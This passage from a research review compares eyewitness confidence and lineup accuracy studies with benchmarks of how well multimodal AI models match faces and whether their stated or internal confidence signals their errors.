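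*Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) tabulates the results, and the table below uses its counts for the lineups that showed all six faces together. About half of those lineups contained the culprit. Ayala and colleagues did not designate an innocent suspect in the other half, so Wixted and Mickes treated a sixth of the picks from those lineups as picks of an innocent suspect. The last column, which is not in their paper, is calculated from the same counts with every filler pick scored as an error.

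| Confidence | Culprit | Innocent suspect (estimated) | Filler | Suspect identification accuracy | Share of all picks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 414 | 9 | 60 | 98% | 86% |
| 70–80 | 219 | 20 | 143 | 92% | 57% |
| 0–60 | 262 | 65 | 474 | 80% | 33% |

In the top row, suspect identification accuracy is $414/(414+9)$, or 98%. But witnesses made 483 picks at this level of confidence, and 69 were wrong, so only 86% of the picks were right. In the bottom row, suspect identification accuracy is 80%, but only 33% of the picks were right. A hesitant witness's pick of the suspect is still some evidence of guilt, because most of the wrong picks are of people the police already know to be innocent.

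An agent choosing in the world has no such filter. Suppose a robot has to find one person's tablets among six similar bottles. Nobody has marked the other five as known mistakes, so if the robot picks one of them, it will hand over the wrong medicine. The fair comparison for its confident choices is the 86%, not the 98%. The witness literature's 97% is not a suitable target or precedent for an agent, because it depends on someone else knowing most of the wrong answers in advance.

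Confidence is still a strong predictor of accuracy on the stricter measure. In the table, accuracy rises with confidence from 33% to 86%, a wider range than the 80% to 98% for suspect picks. But witnesses were somewhat overconfident, as picks made at 70–80% confidence were right only 57% of the time.

### Real witnesses in Houston

Volunteers in an experiment know that nobody will go to prison if they are wrong. The largest test of the claim with real witnesses used 348 six-photo lineups that the robbery division of the Houston police ran for a study in 2013. The suspects were strangers to the witnesses, and the investigators did not know which photograph showed the suspect. Witnesses who picked someone described their choice as "positive", "strong tentative" or "weak tentative". Many had seen a weapon during the robbery, and most were identifying someone of another race. Both factors tend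 to worsen memory for a face.

The researchers did not know which suspects were guilty, so they could not count correct identifications directly. Convictions would not have settled the question, since a witness's identification may be the reason for a conviction. But every filler was known to be innocent, and Wixted and Wells use that fact to estimate accuracy. Witnesses made 72 "positive" picks of suspects and 17 of fillers. (A later table gives 71 suspects.) In a fair lineup, witnesses should pick an innocent suspect no more often than any one of the five fillers. Seventeen filler picks therefore imply about three picks of innocent suspects, which leaves 69 of the 72, or 96%, as correct. If anything, this estimate is slightly low, because some of the 17 filler picks came from lineups in which the suspect was guilty.

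In 2016, Wixted and colleagues made a more formal estimate by fitting a signal detection model to the data. They adjusted the model's values for the strength of witnesses' memories, the criteria for each level of confidence and the share of lineups with a guilty suspect until its predictions matched the actual picks. They estimated that "positive" picks of the suspect were about 97% accurate and "weak tentative" ones closer to 50%.

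Wixted and Mickes checked this method using the experiment by Ayala and colleagues, in which the researchers knew who was guilty. They removed that information and fitted the same model. For the lineups that showed all the faces together, they estimated that 45% contained the culprit, and the true figure was 50%. They also found that confident suspect picks were about 97% accurate in both Houston and the experiment, assuming that half the lineups contained the culprit.

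The Houston estimate depends on the assumption that the lineups were fair. To test this in a sample of 30 lineups, nearly 50 people who had not seen the robberies tried to pick the suspects using only witnesses' descriptions. They succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. Other researchers objected that a lineup can pass this test and still be unfair. For example, a witness might have found the suspect's photograph on social media beforehand, or police might have chosen the suspect for resembling a published picture. Witnesses would then pick an innocent suspect more often than a filler, and the estimate of innocent suspects would be too low.

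Wixted and Mickes responded by adding such a bias to the model, and even a small one made the fit to the Houston data worse. They had first shown that the method could detect bias in 200,000 simulated decisions, but 348 real lineups may be too few to reveal a modest bias. The Houston study is good evidence that confident witnesses are much more reliable than hesitant ones, but weaker evidence for the exact figure of 97%.

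### How often do real cases meet the conditions?

In a commentary accompanying the 2017 review, Elizabeth Loftus and Rachel Greenspan credited it with "important new findings, significant reanalyses of earlier findings", according to the Association for Psychological Science's release *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*. The release also raises the problem of what to conclude in the many cases where police did not follow the recommended procedure.

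Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, argue that the recommended conditions are sufficient but not necessary for confidence to be informative, and that it remains useful in many lineups that don't meet them all. In one experiment, 93% of suspect picks were right whether or not witnesses had heard the warning that the culprit might be absent. Mickes and colleagues worry that jurors who learn to distrust any imperfect lineup will ignore the witness's initial confidence, which is better evidence than whether police followed every rule.

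Wixted and Wells accept that unfair lineups lower accuracy at every level of confidence, although more confident witnesses are still more accurate. In their clearest example, experimenters made the innocent suspect's photograph by slightly altering the culprit's, changing the hair colour, skin tone, nose and face shape. Only about 70% of highly confident suspect identifications were correct. An innocent suspect should rarely look this much like the culprit by chance, but Wixted and Wells point out that police can find such a lookalike by searching for suspects with a surveillance image. Detroit's police searched this way in the Williams and Woodruff cases. An agent that searches a large gallery and shows a witness the best match could also present an innocent lookalike.

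In *Convicting with confidence*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) make a broader attack on what they call the "confidence trumps all" message. Part of their dispute with Wixted is over a claim he made with several colleagues that none of the mistaken witnesses in 161 DNA exoneration cases had been highly confident at first. Wixted and his colleagues cited a study of the trials by the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, who co-wrote the critique.

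Garrett's records don't support such a strong claim. In 34 of the 161 trials, witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first. In others, they had initially picked a filler, another suspect or nobody, or said they had never seen the culprit's face. At least one of these warning signs was present in 91 trials. Nobody knows how confident the witnesses in the other 70 were at the first lineup, because police in the 1980s and 1990s did not usually record it. A complete recording of the identification procedure existed in only four of the 161 cases. Berkowitz and colleagues correctly note that missing records cannot rule out confident mistakes, but the gap is not evidence that such mistakes were common.

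Berkowitz and colleagues' point about contamination matters more for current cases. Even a perfectly run first lineup may not be the first time the witness has seen the suspect since the crime. They imagine a shop clerk who reads about an arrest in a newspaper, decides that the man in the police photograph is the one who punched him, and then confidently picks that man from a lineup. They also report that 46% of the 703 people in a national register convicted partly on mistaken eyewitness evidence had first become suspects because of something an eyewitness remembered. Some of those witnesses had pointed out the person informally before police arranged any test.

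Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019), whose objections Berkowitz and colleagues summarise, doubt that anyone can be certain the procedure in a real case was unbiased. They also warn that a long delay or very dim light could combine with a witness's belief that the culprit is in the lineup to affect confidence in ways researchers cannot predict. An average over many witnesses can also hide differences between them. In one study that Berkowitz and colleagues cite, people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident.

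Wixted and Mickes accept some of this. They say that "confidence trumps all" misstates their view, that each case needs its own assessment, and that a confident pick is unlikely to be reliable if the witness's memory is already contaminated. Both sides agree that courtroom certainty is poor evidence and that initial hesitation is a warning sign. They still disagree about how many real cases meet the conditions, and no study has counted them.

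### Children who are sure

Wixted and Wells made their claim about adults, and a 2021 study by Winsor and colleagues found that high confidence was a less reliable sign of accuracy in younger children. After seeing the culprit under good conditions, children who picked a suspect with high confidence were right 87% of the time at ages 4 to 6, 91% at ages 7 to 9, and 97% at ages 10 to 17.

Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*. Wearing virtual reality headsets, 1,055 children and adults watched two men steal a woman's bags in a park. Each participant then saw a lineup for each thief, but the thief was present in only one of the two lineups. Everyone's memory was weak, with $d'$ between 0.14 and 0.66, and it was not significantly better in people who saw the thieves for 34 seconds than in those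 who saw them for 6. When children picked the suspect and reported the highest level of confidence, they were right only about 56% of the time.

Counting filler picks as errors makes the result much worse. In Moore and colleagues' data, children made 182 picks at the highest confidence level, and 22 of them (12%) were of the thief. The percentage is again this report's own calculation from the published counts.

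The adults' memories were also poor, but they rarely claimed to be sure. They used the highest level of confidence in about 3% of their decisions on lineups that included the thief, compared with 30% for children aged 5 to 8. Adults seem to have noticed that they remembered little, while many young children did not. All eight adults who made a pick with the highest confidence chose fillers. Eight picks are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that confident answers can be wrong even when they are rare.

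Moore and colleagues take their results as evidence against the idea that good lineup procedure makes confident picks highly accurate even when the witness had a poor view. The evidence is strong for children with weak memories. The experiment had too few confident picks from adults to show how the accuracy of those picks changes as the view gets worse.

### Speed and the witness's reasons

Witnesses who pick quickly are also more likely to be right. *Decision time and confidence predict choosers' identification performance in photographic showups* gives the standard explanation that a strong match with memory should make a decision fast, confident and accurate. We can also picture evidence building up for each face until one face has enough for a decision. The culprit's face reaches that point quickly when the memory is clear, but the decision takes longer when the memory is poor and several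 faces compete.

In *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*, Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues (2025) tested whether confidence or response time better predicts accuracy. In their pilot experiment, students saw an angry face for one or five seconds, did word puzzles for a minute, and then judged whether a neutral face belonged to the same person. Each student did this 40 times. Three further experiments added lineups, and in one of them some of the original faces were blurry or grainy.

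Confidence predicted accuracy better than speed did in every comparison. In the first experiment after the pilot, the accuracy of suspect picks ranged from 64% to 96% across levels of confidence, but only from 78% to 91% between slower and faster picks. In the experiment with degraded images, the range was 69% to 93% for confidence and 76% to 79% for speed, and the difference for speed could have been chance. Both confidence and speed were weaker predictors when people rejected the faces. Carlson and colleagues note that earlier research found the highest accuracy among picks that were both fast and confident, so police should record both when they can.

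No single response-time cutoff separates correct identifications from mistaken ones. In an earlier experiment that Carlson and colleagues describe, the best cutoff was 13 seconds when witnesses saw the lineup immediately and 36 seconds when they saw it after a 15-minute delay. Witnesses also took longer with larger lineups. A model's response time depends on its hardware and how much text it writes, as well as how hard the image is, so an agent's fast answer may not reflect a strong match. Developers would have to test whether speed predicts accuracy for each system.

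The reasons witnesses give can also help show whether a pick is right. Ayala and colleagues designed their large experiment mainly to test whether other people could use witnesses' explanations to tell right picks from wrong ones. Wixted and Mickes count the witness's wording among the signals that can add to a confidence rating. A pick that the witness justifies only by saying the face is familiar is a warning sign. Moore and colleagues list such picks among the cases in which high confidence did not mean very high accuracy. The face may be familiar from a newspaper or an earlier photograph. If a witness remembers a particular feature from the crime, other people can check that feature against the lineup. A vision-language model can also describe a feature that supports its choice, but it may do so just as fluently when it is wrong, so someone would need to compare its explanations for right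 and wrong answers before relying on them.

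## How well do multimodal models identify people and objects, and does their confidence reveal their errors?

General multimodal models are much worse than dedicated face recognition software at deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The models' confidence is usually too high, and in one test it was almost identical for right and wrong answers, although training can make it more informative. The best evidence on accuracy comes from tests on faces, but most of the evidence on confidence comes from general questions about images, so few results directly measure how confident a model is when it picks the wrong person or object.

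### Matching faces

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, showed 27 openly available models pairs of face photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Half the pairs in each test set showed the same person, so guessing scores 50%. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B (released in 2024), scored 93.3% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photographs from the web, but only 66.0% on AgeDB-30, which tests recognition across a 30-year age gap. A dedicated face recognition network scored 99.8% and 98.3% on the same two sets.

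Nine of the 27 models averaged within one percentage point of guessing. LLaVA-v1.5-7B, from 2023, scored 50.00% on six sets, the score a model gets by giving the same answer to every pair. Larger models were not reliably better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL averaged 70.3%, while the 7-billion version averaged 76.6%.

The dedicated network scored 98.4% on Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), but this may overstate its lead over the general models. RFW's images and the network's training data both came from MS-Celeb, a large collection of celebrity images, so the network may have trained on some of the same people. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also tested a network of the same design trained on synthetic faces, which avoids this problem. It scored 83.4%, still well ahead of Valley2, the best general model on RFW, at 69.5%.

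### Scores that are too coarse for a strict threshold

A yes-or-no answer gives an operator no way to make the model more cautious. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, therefore asked nine open models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two faces were to belong to the same person. An operator can set a threshold on this stated confidence. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, where the model accepts a pair of different people, but increases false non-matches, where it rejects a pair of the same person. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate equals the false non-match rate. At that threshold, a model with an EER of 10% wrongly accepts one in ten pairs of different people and wrongly rejects one in ten pairs of the same person.

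The table gives Öztürk and colleagues' results on RFW and on IJB-C, a set of photographs and video frames. They dropped the ninth model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, because it gave only two different scores.

| Model | EER, IJB-C | EER, RFW | Same-person pairs accepted on IJB-C with false matches held to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | 29.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.5% | 34.4% | 25.9% |
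| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.4% | 35.0% | 26.4% |
| Idefics3-8B | 11.2% | 35.1% | limit out of reach |
| Valley2 | 16.2% | 39.7% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.9% | 43.1% | limit out of reach |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 30.9% | 49.2% | limit out of reach |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.7% | 50.4% | 1.6% |

FaceLLM-8B, the only one of these models trained specifically on faces, had the lowest EER on both sets. All the models did far worse on RFW than on IJB-C, which Öztürk and colleagues attribute to the number of images. IJB-C averages about 20 images per person, and RFW fewer than four. The researchers had the model score every pairing of one person's images with the other's, then averaged the scores, which evens out random errors. An agent with one reference photograph and one brief view of a face would have even fewer scores to average than the models had on RFW.

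A model can't be held to a false match rate of 0.1% if it gives its highest score to more than 0.1% of pairs of different people. If its highest score is 95 and it gives 95 to 2% of those pairs, even the strictest threshold that accepts any pairs will accept that 2%. Three of the eight models had this problem on IJB-C. (The paper's table has figures for the other five, but its text gives the number that reached 0.1% as four.) The models that reached 0.1% still rejected about three-quarters or more of same-person pairs. On RFW, only three models reached it, and the best of them accepted 1.4% of same-person pairs.

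The measure $d'$ from signal detection theory can hide this weakness. If a model's scores for matching and non-matching faces formed two bell curves of equal width, its EER would be $\Phi(-d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. FaceLLM's average $d'$ on RFW is 1.08, which gives a predicted EER of 29.5%, the same as Öztürk and colleagues measured. On IJB-C, its $d'$ of 4.50 gives a predicted EER of about 1%, but the measured EER is 5% because the scores overlap more than two such curves would. Developers should therefore measure errors at the threshold they plan to use instead of inferring them from $d'$.

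The EER can be misleading in the same way. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) tested the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, from 2025, on matching ordinary photographs with near-infrared ones. Its EER was 2.9% on each of two datasets, but with false matches held to 1%, it accepted 85.7% of same-person pairs on the first and only 35.1% on the second. EdgeFace, a small dedicated network, accepted more than 99% on both. Showing Qwen3-VL one matching and one non-matching example beforehand raised its EER on the first dataset to 8.8%.

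### Dedicated systems

The US standards agency NIST tests dedicated software under a much stricter limit on false matches. The American vendor ROC (2025) reports results from NIST's verification test, which compares visa photographs and border images and limits false matches to one in a million. Three of the eight general models could not meet a limit of one in a thousand.

NIST also tests searches of very large galleries. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, announced in August that it had ranked first in searches of police photographs, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also reported that errors in its visa and border searches had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 submission. Vendors choose which results to advertise, but NIST runs the tests. If these figures are right, dedicated systems are still improving quickly, and general models will have to improve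 even faster to catch up.

NIST (2019) found that dedicated systems also gave weak scores to some correct matches. For at least 5% of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a person had to decide. Current software may do better, but the result shows that a system can rank candidates well and still have no good score threshold for acting on its first choice.

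The choice of non-matching pairs also affects these figures. NIST advises comparing people of similar age, sex and ethnicity, since strangers who look nothing alike are easy to tell apart. About 2,750 of the 10,000 IJB-C comparisons that Öztürk and colleagues sampled were between people of different ethnic groups, so false match rates among people who resemble each other may be higher than the overall rates.

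### Differences between demographic groups

All eight models in the table had their highest EER on African faces in RFW. FaceLLM-8B's EER was 35.3% for African faces and 21.2% for Asian faces. On IJB-C, five of the eight models had their highest EER on white faces, but RFW is the better test of ethnic differences because it has 6,000 pairs for each of its four groups. The IJB-C sample has about 5,000 comparisons between white people and only 670 to 800 within each of the other groups. Gender made less difference than ethnicity on IJB-C.

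Each of these EERs uses a threshold specific to its group. A deployed system will usually apply one threshold to everyone, which can make the gaps much larger. With a single threshold on RFW, FaceLLM's false match rate (how often it mistakes two different people for the same person) was 47.8 percentage points higher for the worst-affected group than for the least-affected, or 4.76 times as high. Those figures imply rates of about 61% and 13%.

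A good fairness score can also mean that a model is equally inaccurate for every group. By one measure of inequality, Ovis1.5 was the fairest model on RFW because its false match rates barely differed between groups. But its EER was 49%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The way researchers ask the question may change which group does best. Qwen2-VL-7B was more accurate on white faces than Asian ones (76.7% against 65.6%) when Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel asked it for a yes or no. But its equal error rate was lower for Asian faces (24.4% against 34.6%) when Öztürk and colleagues asked for a score and gave each group its own threshold. Perhaps the model distinguishes Asian faces better but its built-in cut-off for "yes" suits them worse, though the two tests also differed in other ways. If this explanation is right, an operator could correct the cut-off without retraining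 the model.

### What the face tests leave out

None of these face-matching results shows how well a model can tell apart two medicine bottles or two buttons on a screen. A label or scratch may be enough to distinguish one object from another if it is visible to the camera. Two "Delete" buttons may look exactly alike, so the agent has to use their positions and the text around them.

Look-alikes cause confident mistakes with objects and animals, such as the spacecraft mix-up in *NearID*. *ViLU Learning Vision Language Uncertainties for Failure Prediction* (Lafon, 2025) describes a vision-language model that labels an Eskimo dog a Siberian husky with a high confidence score. This error is about category, not individual identity, but the cause is similar, since the two candidates share most of their visible features.

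The face studies also cover only open models, most of them small and released between 2023 and 2025, so their error rates cannot be assumed to apply to the strongest models of late 2026. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left out commercial models because of licence restrictions on the face datasets. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues also avoided sending biometric data to outside companies.

If a developer forbids its model to name real people, researchers cannot tell from a refusal whether the model could have recognised someone. They can instead ask whether two photographs match, but a model may refuse that too. Discarding refusals can distort the results. In the infrared and thermal tests, two families of models failed to give a usable score for up to 11% of pairs, and the published error rates exclude those pairs. If the excluded pairs were mostly hard ones, the error rates will look too low.

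### Four ways to obtain a confidence score

The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it as a number. Anyone can do this, even with a commercial model. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three categories of vision-language model in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much*. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) found that models often stated confidence between 80 and 100 when their accuracy did not justify it, and lowered it too little as images got worse.

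Some closed models from 2025 were badly overconfident on *VMMU*, a set of Vietnamese questions that require looking at images. *VMMU* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stated an average confidence of 96.8%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.48. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, it was right only about 49% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stated an average confidence of 93.2%, with an ECE of 0.34. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, was the most accurate of the models but stated an average confidence of only 56.7%, with an ECE of 0.18. These questions test knowledge and reasoning as well as vision, so the figures do not show how these models would behave when choosing between two faces.

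Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities can calculate an internal confidence instead. One common formula multiplies the probabilities of the $T$ tokens in the answer and takes the $T$th root:

$$\text{internal confidence}=(p_1p_2\cdots p_T)^{1/T}$$

For "the left bottle" in the earlier example, this gives 0.81 instead of 0.84, so it hides the doubt about "left" almost as much as the ordinary average does. In *Linking Perception Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du (2026) argues for averaging over the whole response because what a model perceives in an image affects all of its answer. That makes sense for a description, but when a model chooses between two candidates, the probability of the deciding word seems a better signal.

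A third approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers. If it picks the left bottle in eight of ten answers, its confidence is 80%. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) describes variants that group answers with the same meaning or slightly alter the question or image each time. Ten answers take roughly ten times the computing, which a robot may not have time for. Agreement also cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. If the wrong bottle looks more like the reference photograph, the model may pick it in all ten answers.

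Developers can also train a second, smaller model to predict the first one's errors. They train it on answers known to be right or wrong, and it learns which internal patterns accompany mistakes. Lafon argues that earlier predictors of this kind worked poorly with vision-language models because they did not account for how the candidate labels relate to one another. Those predictors still gave the husky answer high confidence. An error predictor for identification would need information about the other candidates, since a match that looks convincing alone is doubtful if a second bottle matches almost as well.

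Larger models may be better at estimating their own uncertainty. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2026) compared 18 open and closed models on six sets of visual questions and found that larger models consistently did this better. Some closed models do not provide token probabilities, so the researchers used prompts to obtain a substitute.

### A model with 99.9% confidence and 56% accuracy

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model compressed to run on smaller computers, 2,000 everyday questions about photographs. Erol measured its internal confidence with the root formula above. Confidence averaged 0.999 and was at least 0.9 for every answer, but only 55.6% of the answers were right, giving an ECE of 0.443.

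A 90% threshold would therefore have accepted every answer, including nearly 900 wrong ones. Erol concludes that the score carries no information about which answers are wrong. The published bins do not quite prove this, because a score of 0.9999 could still be more trustworthy than one of 0.998. An AUROC would show whether such small differences distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Even if they do, no one could set a useful threshold by looking at the scores.

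The same model wrote captions for another 2,000 photographs, again with at least 90% confidence in every one. This time its accuracy was 91% and its ECE only 0.087. Accuracy was higher because the marking was easier, with a caption passing if it shared one meaningful word with the reference. The model's confidence was no more informative than before. As with System A in the ten-answer table, the ECE was low because a constant confidence happened to be close to the accuracy.

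Erol suggests that short answers may partly explain the result. After a question such as "What colour is the bus?", nearly all the probability may go to one word, whether or not it is right. Compression could also have affected the scores. The questions were about general visual content, not the identity of an individual, so the result gives reason for caution about this kind of score but is not an error rate for identification.

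### Separating what a model sees from what it infers

Models can give a wrong answer because they misread the image or because they reason badly about what they have seen correctly. VL-Calibration is a training method that makes a model report confidence in each separately. The model first describes the image and then reasons about it, and gives a confidence from 0 to 10 for each stage. The software rescales these to $v$ for vision and $r$ for reasoning, and combines them with a harmonic mean:

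$$c=\frac{2vr}{v+r}$$

The combined figure is closer to the lower of the two confidence scores. If the model's confidence is 90% for its visual perception and 30% for its reasoning, the combined figure is 45%, compared with 60% for an ordinary average.

During training, the model earns a reward for right answers and loses some of it when the combined confidence differs from the outcome. The confidence in seeing needs its own target, but the training data do not say whether the model perceived each image correctly. Xiao and colleagues estimate this by hiding 80% of the image and checking how much the probabilities of the words in the description change. A large change means that the description depended on the image. They combine it with the entropy of the word probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favours one word at each step:

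$$S=\log(\text{change when the image is hidden})-\log(\text{entropy})$$

A high $S$ tells the training process to reward high confidence in seeing.

Xiao and colleagues tested VL-Calibration on 13 sets of questions, mostly about mathematics, diagrams and logic. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL had an ECE of 0.421 and an AUROC of 0.52, so its stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors. After training, its ECE fell to 0.098 and its AUROC rose to 0.76. Accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7%, but the best competing training method reached 70.4%, so most of that gain was not specific to VL-Calibration.

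The improvement came from the new training target for seeing, not from asking for two numbers. When the researchers added the two numbers to an existing training method without that target, ECE was 0.164, compared with 0.167 for a single number.

In one test that comes closer to an agent's problem, they removed the images from a set of mathematics questions, which made the questions unanswerable. The original 4-billion-parameter model's average stated confidence was still 70%, compared with 22% for the retrained model. With the images restored, the retrained model's average was 83%.

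The method may work less well on look-alikes. If a robot examines the heart tablets and mistakes them for the old medicine bottle, its description depends on the image and it is confident in its wording, so $S$ is high and training would reward confidence in the mistake. $S$ can detect when a model ignores the image, but not when it uses the image and confuses two similar things. This follows from the formula but still needs to be tested experimentally. Xiao and colleagues found that $S$ distinguished correct from incorrect image descriptions with an AUROC of 0.75, with correctness judged by another AI model, but they tested general descriptions rather than identifications.

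### Confidence that ignores the reasoning

A model can write "wait, I should recheck" several times, reach a wrong answer and still state high confidence. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (September 2026), Yang, Han and colleagues investigated why, using Qwen3-VL before and after VL-Calibration training.

The first experiment replaced the image description, reasoning or final answer in the model's response, then asked the model for its confidence again. On four sets of mathematics questions, swapping the final answer left the 4-billion-parameter model's confidence nearly unchanged in 58–72% of comparisons. After VL-Calibration training, that share rose to 78–89%. If an agent choosing between bottles behaved similarly, it would give "the left one" and "the right one" nearly the same confidence.

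The researchers then hid the model's reasoning from it before it stated its confidence. Hiding a quarter, half or three-quarters of the reasoning lowered confidence slightly, but confidence rose again when they hid all of it. Across ten sets of questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's confidence was on average 8 percentage points higher with its reasoning than without it. After VL-Calibration training, its confidence was about 2 points lower with the reasoning than without it.

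More than half of the retrained 4-billion-parameter model's responses contained a phrase such as "actually" or "let me recheck", but confidence did not consistently fall after these phrases.

Yang and colleagues conclude that calibration training can make confidence less dependent on reasoning. Their first experiment does not compare the original and retrained models cleanly, because the researchers had to edit the two groups' responses differently. For the larger models, the share of comparisons in which a new image description barely changed confidence rose only from 64–73% to 70–79%. The experiment with hidden reasoning is more convincing, because the retrained models became more confident without their reasoning on 17 of 20 combinations of model size and question set.

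Confidence can still be useful even if it does not depend on the written reasoning. On the same ten sets of questions, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.77, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. The model may have learned to recognise which questions are hard. That would help an agent decide which cases to pass to a person, but it would not help the agent notice a mistake in an easy case.

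The same experiments are relevant to whether people should trust a model's explanation of its choice. Yang and colleagues gave the models responses that each contained one deliberate error. False details about the image had less effect on confidence than errors in the reasoning or the answer. If this carries over to identification, a model might describe a scar that is not in the photograph and be just as sure of the match. The questions were mostly mathematical, so someone needs to repeat the test with faces and objects.

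### Does calibration make errors harder to find?

Developers often calibrate a finished model by converting its raw confidence scores into more realistic ones. Byun and Ben Abacha (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tried this on questions about medical images, with three model families including Qwen3-VL. One method, Platt scaling, converts the scores using an S-shaped curve. It reduced calibration error but left AUROC the same, as relabelling did for System B, because a curve that always rises keeps the answers in the same order. The researchers improved both measures only when they added new information from a separate check for claims that the image did not support.

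Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs*, go further and argue that standard calibration itself impairs error detection. They studied models like CLIP, which label an image by comparing it with a list of category names. Suppose such a model is perfectly calibrated and an operator accepts every answer with at least 70% confidence. If the accepted answers have an average confidence of 85%, then by definition 15% of them are wrong. In general, for confidence $C$ and threshold $t$:

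$$\text{share of accepted answers that are right}=\mathbb{E}[C\mid C\ge t]$$

This is below 100% unless the model is completely certain of every answer it gives above the threshold.

Huang and colleagues therefore train confidence to follow an S-shaped relationship with accuracy instead. With one of their moderate settings, answers given 70% confidence should be right about 89% of the time, and those given 30% confidence only about 11%. Confidence then separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

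Their equation is correct, but it does not show that calibration causes the errors. A model that gave every right answer 100% confidence and every wrong answer 0% would be perfectly calibrated and would also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Real models can't do this because they lack the information to tell which answers are wrong. Huang and colleagues' method can supply some of that information, because a small extra network adjusts each answer's confidence using the image and the predicted label. Merely converting 89% to 70% and 11% to 30% would not change how the answers rank, so it would not find any more errors.

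An agent that used their scores directly would also misjudge its risks, since it would treat an 89% chance of being right as 70%. Developers could avoid this by training the extra network to separate right answers from wrong ones, then converting its scores into realistic probabilities. The conversion would preserve that separation, for the same reason that Platt scaling left AUROC unchanged.

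## Does confidence fall when the view is poor?

Adults who saw a culprit from far away rarely claim to be sure when they pick someone from a lineup. In a 2026 test, two small vision-language models stayed almost as confident when photographs became too dark for them to recognise what was shown. A larger model from the same family as one of them did better, but only on the researcher's measure of its internal confidence.

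### Why a weak memory should make witnesses stricter

According to signal detection theory, the weaker a witness's memory, the more guilty and innocent faces overlap in how strongly they match it, so a match of a given strength is less convincing. The likelihood-ratio theory holds that witnesses compensate by requiring a stronger match before they say they are sure. Semmler, Dunn, Mickes and Wixted proposed this theory for eyewitnesses in 2018, following earlier work on memory for lists of words and pictures.

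Take a witness who judges a single face. Put the average match for innocent faces at 0 and the average for the culprit at $d'$, in units of their common standard deviation. The likelihood ratio compares how often guilty and innocent faces produce a match of strength $x$:

$$LR(x)=e^{\,d'x-d'^2/2}$$

Suppose the witness claims certainty only when this ratio is at least $k$. Solving for $x$ gives the match they need:

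$$x=\frac{d'}{2}+\frac{\ln k}{d'}$$

With $k=9$ and a good memory ($d'=2$), the witness needs a match of at least 2.1 to be confident. About 46% of guilty faces and 1.8% of innocent ones reach it, so if the two are equally common, 96% of confident identifications are right. With a poorer memory ($d'=1$), the required match rises to 2.7. Then 4.5% of guilty faces and 0.35% of innocent ones reach it, and 93% of confident identifications are right. If the witness with the poorer memory kept the old criterion of 2.1, they would be confident three times as often, but only 88% of their confident identifications would be right.

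By contrast, if the witness says a hesitant yes whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence ($k=1$), the match required for that answer falls from 1 to 0.5 as memory weakens. The criteria for hesitant and certain answers therefore move apart. Wixted and Mickes found this pattern when they fitted a signal detection model to data from the experiment by Ayala and colleagues.

Witnesses don't have to do this arithmetic, but they need to know that their memory is poor. Moore and colleagues point to an experiment in which answering easy or difficult questions before a lineup changed what witnesses believed about their memory, without changing how well they could tell faces apart. Someone who wrongly believes they had a good view will require too little evidence.

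### From 10 feet to 210

In the experiment by Ayala and colleagues, participants made over 400 high-confidence picks of the suspect at 10 feet, the shortest simulated distance, and only 33 at 210 feet, the longest. The share of participants making such picks fell from 33% to under 3%, but the picks were still 89% accurate at 210 feet.

The 89% leaves out picks of fillers, so it supports the theory less strongly than it appears to. At 210 feet, almost half of all high-confidence picks were of fillers. The last column below is the product of the two columns before it, which come from Wixted and Mickes. It estimates how often a confident pick of anyone was right.

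| Viewing distance | Confident picks that landed on a suspect | Suspect identification accuracy | All confident picks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 60 feet | 88% | 98% | about 86% |
| 110 and 160 feet | 73% | 96% | about 70% |
| 210 feet | just over half | 89% | just under half |

Witnesses at 210 feet became much more cautious, but not enough to keep their confident picks accurate when filler picks are included. This measure matters for an agent because it cannot discard its filler picks.

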